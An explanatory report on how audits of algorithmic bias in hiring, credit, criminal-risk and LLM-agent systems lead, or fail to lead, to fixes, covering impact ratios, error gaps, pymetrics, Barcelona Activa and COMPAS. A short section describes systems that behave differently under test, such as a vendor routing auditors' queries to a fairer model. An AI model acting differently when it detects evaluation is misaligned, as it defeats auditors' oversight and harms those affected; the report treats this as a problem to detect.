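# How Audit Findings of Algorithmic Bias Lead to Fixes in Deployed AI Systems

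## What is an algorithmic audit, and what counts as fixing what it finds?

An algorithmic audit systematically tests how an automated system behaves, or how its makers developed it, against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone accountable for the result. The audits discussed here examine whether systems treat groups of people alike when they sort job applications, set credit limits, recognise faces, choose who sees an advertisement or pick out benefit claims for investigation. If an audit finds that a system doesn't, someone still has to change the system, and someone has to check that the change worked.

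*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces algorithm audits back to paired tests for housing discrimination. Researchers sent the same landlord two testers who were alike in nearly everything except, say, ethnicity, and compared how the landlord treated them. Auditors now use scripts, simulated accounts and controlled datasets instead of testers (*Data Patching*, 2026).

Much research on fairness doesn't qualify as auditing. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) surveyed 341 academic audit studies along with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They count a study as an audit only if it measures an identified target against expectations that the auditor has spelled out, with accountability as the aim. They also ask for independence, but only from the team that built the system, so auditors may work for the same company as the engineers. An identified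 target matters for repair because nobody in particular is responsible for acting on a finding about face recognition in general.

### Who sees the result, and who can act on it

In an internal audit, staff at the organisation that builds or runs the system examine it and report their findings to their managers. These auditors have the best access. In the survey behind *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), no in-house auditor reported lacking access to data or to the technical side of the system, while 58% of hired auditors and 50% of independent ones did. In-house auditors are also closest to the people who can change the code, but they often can't make those people change it. Companies seldom publish internal audits, so outsiders can't tell whether anything changed.

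External audits are done by outsiders, and it matters a great deal whether the company pays them. Hired auditors include consultancies, law firms and sometimes academics under contract. The client sees the report first, and the contract usually determines who else may read it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope, and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing the results. The paper also cites a two-year randomised trial in environmental auditing, where auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the inspected firm paid them. Environmental auditing is a different industry, but there is no obvious reason why the incentive to please a paying client would be weaker in algorithmic auditing.

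In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), practitioners at the auditing firm BABL AI, propose that paid audits should judge systems against public criteria and reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. They also call for safeguards against conflicts of interest and at least partial disclosure. Without disclosure, they argue, neither the public nor a regulator can press the client to make changes. New York City's audit law for hiring tools partly meets these demands by requiring employers to publish a summary of the results.

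Independent outside auditors, mostly journalists, academics and campaign groups, have no contract with the company. They usually have only black-box access, so they can send inputs and look at outputs but can't see the model, its data or its code. The best-known example is Gender Shades, the 2018 test of commercial face-analysis products. These auditors publish their results, which regulators and lawyers might then use, but they can't change the system themselves. Regulators are also outsiders, but they can sometimes demand access and impose fines.

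Writers use different terms for the same kinds of audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), like many other works, calls in-house audits first-party, hired audits second-party and independent audits third-party. But Birhane and colleagues call hired auditors "internal", Lam and colleagues call them "external" if the safeguards are strong enough, and Raji and colleagues point out that some people call a paid consultant a "third party". So when a company says a third party has audited its product, you still need to know who paid the auditor to judge whether the audit was independent.

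Seeing the result also gives auditors little power to act on it. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 28 of 43 auditors had no commitment from the audited organisation to deal with problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that were never made. The 80% counts every auditor with at least one ignored recommendation, so companies may have adopted most of the others.

### The impact ratio and the error gap

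Suppose a hiring tool screens 300 applicants and selects 100 of the 200 in group A and 35 of the 100 in group B. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, so the rates are 50% and 35%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

35% ÷ 50% = 0.70

The usual test is the four-fifths rule, from US federal hiring guidelines adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is only 0.70 of the highest group's. To reach 0.80, the tool would have had to select 40 members of Group B instead of 35.

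A ratio on its own can mislead when the numbers are small, so auditors also ask whether chance could explain the difference. The standard check pools the two groups (135 selected out of 300, or 45%) and divides the gap between the rates by the gap that random variation would typically produce:

z = (0.50 − 0.35) ÷ √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.5

A z beyond about 1.96 in either direction is statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. If the tool favoured neither group, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about once in seventy tries. With a fifth of the applicants and the same rates (20 of 40 against 7 of 20), the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would drop to 1.1, too low to rule out chance. Adverse impact here requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference.

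The guidelines behind the rule may be rescinded. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that their framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, according to *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed them from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda pointed to a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Auditors will presumably keep computing the ratio even if the guidelines are rescinded, since New York City's law requires it.

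The error gap is the difference between a system's error rates for its worst-served and best-served groups. Unlike the impact ratio, it takes into account whether the tool selected the right people. Suppose 120 of the applicants in group A and 60 of those in group B could do the job well, and the tool picks 90 of the 120 and 30 of the 60. It then misses 25% of the qualified people in group A and 50% of those in group B, so the error gap is 25 percentage points. In practice, the 120 and the 60 are hard to know, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. Face recognition is easier to audit in this respect, since the auditor can know who is in the photograph.

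Both measures also depend on where in the process the auditor takes them. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a semi-automated recruitment system at the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, found parity overall but substantial disparities between decision stages and between sectors.

### From a finding to a repair

There are seven steps from audit to fix. The auditor reports, the organisation accepts the finding, engineers diagnose the cause, someone chooses a remedy, the company releases the changed system, someone retests it, and people harmed by the old version get redress. Descriptions of auditing tend to stop early in this sequence. Kun compares a model of accountability with one seven-stage account of the audit process, which runs from discovering harms to advocacy, and finds that none of the account's stages neatly matches updating the system. In Kun's own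 model, the update is a separate last state, after judgment and sanction, because Kun sees the purpose of accountability as improving future behaviour.

The first obstacle to a fix is getting the developer to accept the finding. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) revisits the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Both sides were describing the same data, but nobody had set the standard beforehand, so the developer could treat the finding as a disagreement about definitions rather than a fault. Financial regulation has one incentive for accepting findings.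 Raji and colleagues note that the US body that inspects accounting firms does not publish a deficiency if the firm corrects it within 12 months.

Diagnosing the cause of a disparity takes more access than detecting it. The 0.70 ratio in the example could come from training data with too few members of group B, from a model that learned to imitate biased hiring managers, or from a cut-off that happens to fall where group B's scores are clustered. An auditor with black-box access can measure the ratio but may have little idea which of these caused it, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

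Release is a separate step because the vendor that builds a system and the deployer that uses it on people are often different organisations, and a corrected version does nothing for applicants until the deployer installs it. A retest is necessary because, as *Data Patching* points out, findings may no longer apply once a system has changed. This is true of clean results as well as bad ones. Fixing the tool does not give the job to the 30 qualified people in group B whom it has already turned down, and redress for them comes last, if it happens at all.

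An audit can satisfy a formal standard and leave most of this out. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five audit reports on software that forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA. All five could pass as compliant with the relevant standard. Under that standard, auditors are meant to restrict where a laboratory may use the software, based on the failures they observe, but none of the five reports did so. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which isn't about bias, describes a more demanding procedure. Under its proposal, each required fix gets a named owner and a deadline, the auditors return to verify it, and any restrictions lift only when the status changes to "Remediation Verified".

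### The possible remedies

Remediation covers any change that someone makes because of a finding. The options run roughly from the narrowest reach to the widest:

- A threshold change moves the score that an applicant needs and leaves the model alone.
- Retraining fits the model again, perhaps with a penalty for unequal errors.
- Dataset revision changes the examples that the model learns from. It can benefit other systems too, if their owners retrain on the new data.
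- A new prediction target changes the question, for instance from "whom did past managers hire?" to "who did well in the job?"
- Restricted use keeps the system but limits what it may decide, or about whom.
- Withdrawal takes it out of service. Twitter did this for most image previews after users noticed bias in its automatic cropping, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).
- Compensation reaches back to people whom the system has already harmed, with money or a fresh decision.

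The first two can be applied to the hiring tool. The employer could lower the cut-off for everyone, which would let through 30 more people from group A and 20 more from group B. Or it could keep to 135 places and retrain the model, so that 8 of those places move from group A to group B. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example, but are consistent with one another.

| | Selected, A | Selected, B | Impact ratio | z | Qualified people missed, A and B | Error gap |
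|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As audited | 100 (50%) | 35 (35%) | 0.70 | 2.5 | 25% and 50% | 25 points |
| Lower cut-off | 130 (65%) | 55 (55%) | 0.85 | 1.7 | 12.5% and 30% | 17.5 points |
| Retrained model | 92 (46%) | 43 (43%) | 0.93 | 0.5 | 30% and 35% | 5 points |

Either change satisfies the four-fifths rule. Lowering the cut-off makes neither group worse off, but the employer has to interview 50 more people, and the tool still misses qualified members of group B more than twice as often as those of group A. An auditor who looked only at the impact ratio would conclude that the lower cut-off had fixed the problem. Retraining closes most of the error gap without adding interviews, but some people in group A lose places they would otherwise have had.

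### Three tests of a repair

Asking whether the deployed system changed is a stricter test than asking whether the audit had an effect. Birhane and colleagues counted many kinds of impact, including press coverage of a neglected harm, and still found that only some audits led to accountability. An apology or a new set of principles can be worthwhile, but it leaves the same tool in use. Even a better dataset, such as those IBM released after criticism of its face analysis, changes nothing for the people a system is used on until a product trained on it is deployed.

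The best evidence that a company has fixed a problem is a follow-up audit, in which someone the company doesn't pay repeats the original test on the new version. The company's own word is weak evidence. Raji and colleagues point to Facebook, where it took recurring audits to reveal that discrimination in job and housing advertisements had continued after the company said it would stop.

A system can pass the other two tests without leaving the affected people better off. Suppose the next version of the hiring tool still selects 35 people from group B but only 87 from group A. The impact ratio rises to just over 0.80, z falls to 1.4, and an honest retest would confirm both numbers. Yet thirteen people in group A have lost their places without anyone in group B gaining one. This is called levelling down, and an auditor can't tell it from a real improvement by the impact ratio alone. Withdrawing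 the tool may not help group B either, because the human screeners who take over may select them at a lower rate than the tool did. Checking whether people ended up better off requires records of what happened to them afterwards. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, about two in five auditors lacked access to the system's decisions, and a similar share lacked access to reports of harm after deployment.

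## Which biases can audits detect, and which do they miss?

The biases an audit can detect, and whether it can find their cause, depend mostly on what the auditor can examine. Auditors with plenty of data can still miss a bias if they average the results in a way that hides it. This happened with pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tools, whose models passed two checks before a third found adverse impact in dozens of jobs.

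### What each kind of access reveals

In-house teams can see the full system, regulators and trusted third parties usually see at least part of it, and most other outsiders have only black-box access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. Records of real decisions are a separate kind of access, since a company can share them with outsiders without revealing the model. Auditors can also use these records to find disparities that appear only in live use, as with Meta's ad delivery.

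| What the auditor has | What it can show | Causes it can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Different outcomes or error rates on the auditor's own test cases | Few: it shows which inputs go wrong, but not whether the data, the model or the cut-off is to blame |
| Paired tests | Whether changing one attribute changes the decision | Reliance on that attribute, or on an obvious signal of it such as a name |
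| Records of real decisions | What happened to real people, by group, job and stage | The job or stage where the gap opens, but often not the component that opened it |
| Model, data and development records | How the makers built, tested and approved the system | Unrepresentative data, a bad prediction target, a protected attribute among the inputs, a test on the wrong population |

Black-box audits can take many queries. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) measured how many cases an auditor needs, on average, to check whether a model selects two groups at different rates. For one model, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions needed 2,349. An auditor who saw the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities, needed 708. A logit shows how far a person fell from the cut-off as well as on which side. However, the second auditor measures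 a stand-in for the gap in decisions, and the two can differ if one group's scores cluster near the cut-off.

A paired test, like those used to study housing discrimination, comes closer to identifying a cause. If changing only the name on a CV changes the decision, the system must be responding to the name or to something it suggests. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters used this approach, sending about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. They found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). But the economists saw only whether an employer called back, so they couldn't tell whether a person or an algorithm had turned an application down.

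Paired tests also require an attribute that the auditor can isolate. Pymetrics judges people by how they play online games, so the auditor has no name to swap. A language model may infer gender from the hobbies or career on a CV, in which case changing "he" to "she" makes little difference and the model looks unbiased.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, get around this by changing the model's internal state instead of the text. They first find a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, that corresponds to a concept such as gender. Then they remove explicit mentions of gender from a test case, push the activations along that direction, and check whether the decision changes. They tested this on simulated decisions in trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The method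 often showed that decisions depended substantially on protected attributes where paired prompts had shown little or no dependence.

This could be an artefact of tampering with the model, but rewording the inputs in a different way also exposed bias that the first paired tests had missed. The result is still about simulated decisions. It shows that the model's representation of gender affects its answers, but not where in the training data that came from.

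### The pymetrics models that passed

Employers send applicants to pymetrics to play games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of 50 or more of the employer's current staff from that of people in its general database, then uses the model to recommend applicants who play like the staff. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who have stated their race and gender. The company says it retrains or abandons any model that fails the four-fifths rule.

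In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University to check this process. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they didn't alter the audit's methods or results. To help protect their independence, the auditors had the full payment made to the university as a grant before they delivered their findings. They could also publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem.

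The auditors had access to pymetrics' source code and the working files for seven completed models, including the full data for one, which outsiders rarely get. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and didn't use race or gender to train the models. When the auditors posed as a dishonest employer and supplied manipulated staff data, they couldn't get a biased model past the checks. They also found that some groups had more missing gameplay data than others, which could have skewed the results, but filling the gaps by other methods made no substantial difference. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

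The verdict covered what the company did before release. By agreement, the auditors didn't question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They didn't ask whether the games predict job performance or examine the company's annual checks on models already in use. They worried that the bias group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job, but they relied on the annual checks, which they hadn't examined, to catch any such problem.

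In the second check, pymetrics' own researchers analyzed selection rates among real candidates and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the published analysis reported only aggregate results.

### What the same records show job by job

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics's records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company had no power to edit or veto the research. When pooled, the records look much as pymetrics had described them. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

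Pooling results across jobs can hide large disparities, because a job that favours a group offsets one that disfavours it. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose each job draws 100 Black and 100 white applicants. The tool recommends 60% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for the warehouse job, and 30% and 50% for the finance job. The pooled rates are 45% and 50%, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, which looks acceptable even though the ratio for the finance job is 0.60.

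Bommasani and colleagues followed US guidelines in applying the four-fifths rule to each job. They excluded positions with too few applicants of known race. Of the 772 positions remaining for the comparison involving Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact.

Some of those could be false alarms, since 772 tests will produce some significant results by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the tool favoured nobody, and uses a stricter cutoff than the usual 5%, so that on average no more than about 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. After the correction, 10.6% of the positions still showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

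The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants (39,986 applications). Stanford HAI's summary gives this as 26% of Black applicants, but the percentage refers to applications; 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and these positions received 14.74% of applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups in those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

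The 2020 auditors' calculations may still have been correct, because a model can pass on a bias group drawn from past players around the world and fail on the people who apply for one job in one city. Alternatively, pymetrics may have changed its code after the audit, or customised some models for clients, which the audit didn't cover. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how the company had developed the models, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

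The right fix depends on the cause. If the bias group is at fault, pymetrics should test on each job's own applicants. If the problem is which employees an employer picks as examples, a better test will flag more models without making them fairer. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

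The records run from December 2018 to December 2022, so they can't show how the current models behave. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers had no independent measure of who was suited to the jobs, and they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't by itself make a practice illegal.

Data covering many employers also revealed a harm that no single employer's audit could find. Pymetrics reuses a player's results for 330 days, so one poor result can affect a person's applications to several employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% weren't recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In the data from Kline, Rose and Walters, where employers didn't share a vendor, rejection from every position was about as common as expected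 by chance. An impact ratio wouldn't detect this harm, because the people rejected everywhere needn't belong to any one group.

### An audit of the whole process in Barcelona

A job seeker's chances also depend on what people do before and after the model runs. *Applied and Filtered* examined this longer process at Barcelona Activa, where analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, then draw up a shortlist and send it to the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between 2017 and 2022.

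Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is close to parity. For jobs paying under €15,000, analysts shortlisted women and men at the same rate. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, they shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.77 among candidates aged 46 to 55, while women were at no disadvantage for part-time jobs. People over 55 didn't appear in the data at all, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The service may have failed to register them, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

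Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates. The platform let analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody had recorded whether they did, what search terms they used or which candidates a search left out. The gaps could have come from who registered, from the platform or from the analysts' choices, and the auditor couldn't separate the three. Barcelona Activa therefore had little basis for choosing whether to recruit more widely, get the vendor to change its ranking or give analysts stricter rules. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so some of the gap might reflect differences in qualifications.

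A gap measured in a follow-up audit may have shrunk for reasons other than a fix. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to reduce it. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same period, which may explain part of the change. If the agency had introduced a fix in 2018 and retested in 2022, the fix would have looked successful even if it had done nothing.

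Audits of full AI systems are unusual. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which 57% of measures for responsible AI assessed the model and only 3% assessed the full system.

### When nobody has recorded race or gender

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. In Barcelona, 24% of records didn't list gender. Pymetrics told its 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players filled in its demographic survey, yet race is missing for 60% of the applicants in the later dataset. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for demographic information, which may account for some of the difference. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data made them undercount adverse impact, because they had to drop positions where few people stated their race. That seems likely, though people who state their race may also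 score differently from those who don't.

One way to fill the gap is to infer race from surname and address. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method to examine car loans, because lenders generally don't record race outside mortgages. It starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname, then adjusts them for the make-up of the area where the person lives:

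P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(race | area) ÷ P(race)

Take a simplified country that is 85% white and 15% Black, and a surname whose bearers are 40% Black. For someone with that name in an area that is half Black, the two weights are:

Black: 0.40 × 0.50 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.33

White: 0.60 × 0.50 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.35

The probability that the person is Black is 1.33 ÷ (1.33 + 0.35), or 79%. In an area that is 5% Black, the probability for someone with the same surname is 17%.

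The method will therefore often mistake Black people in mostly white areas for white people, and the reverse. If these errors are unrelated to who gets selected, they mix the groups together and make a disparity look smaller. The hiring tool in the earlier example selected 50% of group A and 35% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. If 30% of the people labelled B belong to A, and 15% of those labelled A belong to B, the measured rates become 47.8% for A and 39.5% for B. The ratio rises to 0.83, so the tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule when it actually fails.

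Errors in estimating race can also exaggerate a disparity. Suppose the Black loan applicants whom the method mislabels tend to live in richer areas and get approved more often. Those it labels correctly will then have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole. An estimate good enough to reveal a disparity may still be too rough for deciding which individuals should receive compensation.

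Bommasani and colleagues couldn't have used the method on pymetrics, because they didn't have applicants' names. It would also have suited the data badly, because US census tables are of little use for applicants abroad and the most common city in the records was London.

### Systems that behave differently under test

A company might also cheat to pass an audit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* cites the precedent of Volkswagen, whose software detected when a diesel car was being tested and cut its emissions until the test ended. Similarly, a vendor of hiring tools could easily spot an auditor submitting thousands of near-identical CVs from one account, and send those CVs to a more carefully balanced model. It could also show auditors code that it doesn't use on real applicants.

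Wilson and colleagues took precautions against this. They kept their tests secret from pymetrics, and they watched one of its data scientists train and deploy a model to confirm that the process matched the files they had. But pymetrics selected those files and hosted the computer the auditors worked on, and the auditors acknowledge that they assumed good faith. When a model always gives the same output for the same input, as pymetrics's models do, an auditor with the model and the records of real decisions could do a stronger check by rerunning old applications and seeing whether the scores match.

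A vendor can also get a misleading passing result without intending to deceive anyone. Cyberey and colleagues warn that vendors tend to train models to do well on the tests they expect, which improves the results but leaves the underlying bias in place. Paired tests that swap names are an obvious target because they are well known.

### What crowd audits add

Professional auditors mostly look for bias where they already expect it, such as in hiring and credit. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, make small decisions in far more areas. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) used a national survey of how Americans spend their time to generate everyday dilemmas, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. For each dilemma, GPT-5.4 played 20 characters from each of several racial,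 gender or political groups and chose between two actions.

The researchers collected 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, only 25% of very conservative characters filled in the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. In another, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. When the researchers tested two other companies' models on 306 of the cases, the models ranked the groups in the same order more than 90% of the time.

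After the software had found these cases, 500 US adults made 8,010 comparisons, each time picking which of two cases more urgently needed a bias review. Their choices would have been hard to predict from the usual audit measures. The size of the gap affected their choices in cases about politics, but hardly at all in cases about race or gender. They gave more weight to high stakes and to cases where every member of a group made the same choice, which many participants found implausible.

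However, crowds also miss some biases. Participants who compared the same pair of cases agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Some accepted a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed. In one case, female characters more often set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful, while another thought it was realistic. Cases about gender identity ranked lowest overall. A developer who addressed cases in ranked order would reach the most widely shared stereotypes last.

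The 506 cases also don't show how common these biases are, because the researchers were looking for them. When a dilemma showed no disparity, they regenerated it up to three times, and they didn't correct for the repeated attempts. The model also had each character's race, gender or politics from the start, whereas an agent in real use may have to infer them from a user's history. It therefore isn't clear how many of these disparities real users encounter.

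## Why does bias often persist after it has been found?

A disparity can persist even after an audit has measured it correctly. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, the auditors and the vendor, Northpointe, largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which ones mattered.

### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica report, concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists got the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request to the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. They took the scores from before trial, matched them to criminal records, and checked who was arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists grouped all scores above 4, which count as medium or high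 risk, as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who had no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating, and white defendants who were arrested again were more likely than Black ones to get a lower-risk rating. Northpointe based its defence on the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups.

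Critics also attacked the details of the audit. Some thought that only the highest scores should count as high risk, but when ProPublica tried this, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to get a false high-risk rating. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had mistakenly kept some reoffenders in the data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica had complained about, but it distorted the figures in the last row, which Northpointe relied on.

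### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by arithmetic. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool wrongly flags. It depends on three other numbers:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool flags.

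An example shows where the formula comes from. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, a tool whose PPV and TPR are both 0.6 flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 must be 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people and is wrong about 200 of them. Since 500 people don't reoffend, the false positive rate is 200 ÷ 500, or 40%.

Suppose the same tool is used on another 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.3, so 300 of them reoffend. It flags 300 people, of whom 180 reoffend and 120 don't. Since 700 people in this group don't reoffend, the tool wrongly flags about 17% of them (120 ÷ 700). A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both, but someone who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

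The Broward County figures fit the formula. With the same PPV and TPR as Black defendants, white defendants would have had a false positive rate of 27% instead of 23%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference in base rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that covers scores as well as yes-or-no flags. They set three requirements: a score means the same thing in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and so do people who don't reoffend. A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly. It can approximately meet all three only if at least one of those conditions is approximately true. The proof applies to any method of producing scores, so human judges face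 the same limit.

A developer can still choose which measure to give up. In the example, it could keep the PPV at 0.6 and lower the first group's false positive rate to 17%, but the tool would then flag only 26% of that group's reoffenders instead of 60%. A more accurate tool would also make the gap much smaller. With a PPV and TPR of 0.9, the false positive rates would be 10% and about 4%. COMPAS was much less accurate than that. Given two defendants, one of whom reoffended sooner, it ranked them correctly about 64% of the time in ProPublica's test and 68% in Northpointe's own. Northpointe cited 70% as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy.

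The arithmetic doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased, either. Its base rates come from arrest data, and many offences never lead to an arrest. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, bias accounts for some of the difference in base rates and some of the apparent accuracy of the higher-risk ratings.

The false positives also matter more when a high score brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high-risk a longer sentence than everyone else. If the high-risk group gets a year and everyone else gets no time, then with the Broward County error rates, Black defendants who wouldn't have reoffended would serve 5.4 months on average, and white defendants who wouldn't have reoffended would serve 2.8. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and there's no good reason to leave the decision to the company selling the tool.

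### What happened to COMPAS

In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's report, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, within limits. Judges can't use a score to determine how severe a sentence should be, and they should explain that it was only one of many factors, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). The court also required written cautions with the scores, including one about how the tool classifies minority defendants, but it did not change the scores themselves.

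The Wisconsin Department of Corrections wrote in a fact sheet from that period that it didn't expect to change how it used COMPAS. When local columnist Bruce Murphy asked whether the tool's possible bias concerned the department, its spokesperson didn't answer the question. Staff completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025, and the state spent $1,156,321 on the vendor's software, according to the department's *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). The department also uses the scores to decide who gets into treatment and education programmes, so a high score can bring help as well as closer supervision.

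Defendants might not be better off if courts stopped using COMPAS. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than 10,000 Broward County court records from before and after the county introduced it. Judges became much less likely to lock up people whom COMPAS rated low-risk, and more likely to lock up those it rated high-risk. Overall, confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but less for Black defendants, so the racial gap widened. Other changes in the courts over the same period could explain these results. But if COMPAS caused them, withdrawing it might narrow the gap by sending more people of both races to jail.

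### Other grounds for disputing a finding

Even if everyone agrees on the measure, a company can say the disparity is noise. Suppose 50 people in each of two groups apply for a job and the tool selects about half of them. The difference between the groups' selection rates has to be about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 5,000 people in each group, about 2 points is enough. Groups shrink quickly when auditors combine attributes, for instance to look at Black women over 50.

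Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that standard audits often flag disparities in small groups that are essentially noise, while their fixed thresholds miss real disparities in large groups. Ferrara instead calculates the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. For any smaller disparity, the result is inconclusive, although a company may prefer to report it as a pass.

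A company can also say that a legitimate factor explains the gap. If a hiring tool ranks graduates higher and one group has fewer of them, the tool may treat graduates from every group alike and still select the groups at different rates. Ferrara tests whether a ranking still depends on a protected attribute after accounting for such factors. But the test can't show whether the job really needs a degree, which may be the actual point of disagreement.

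### When one organisation has the model and another sees the harm

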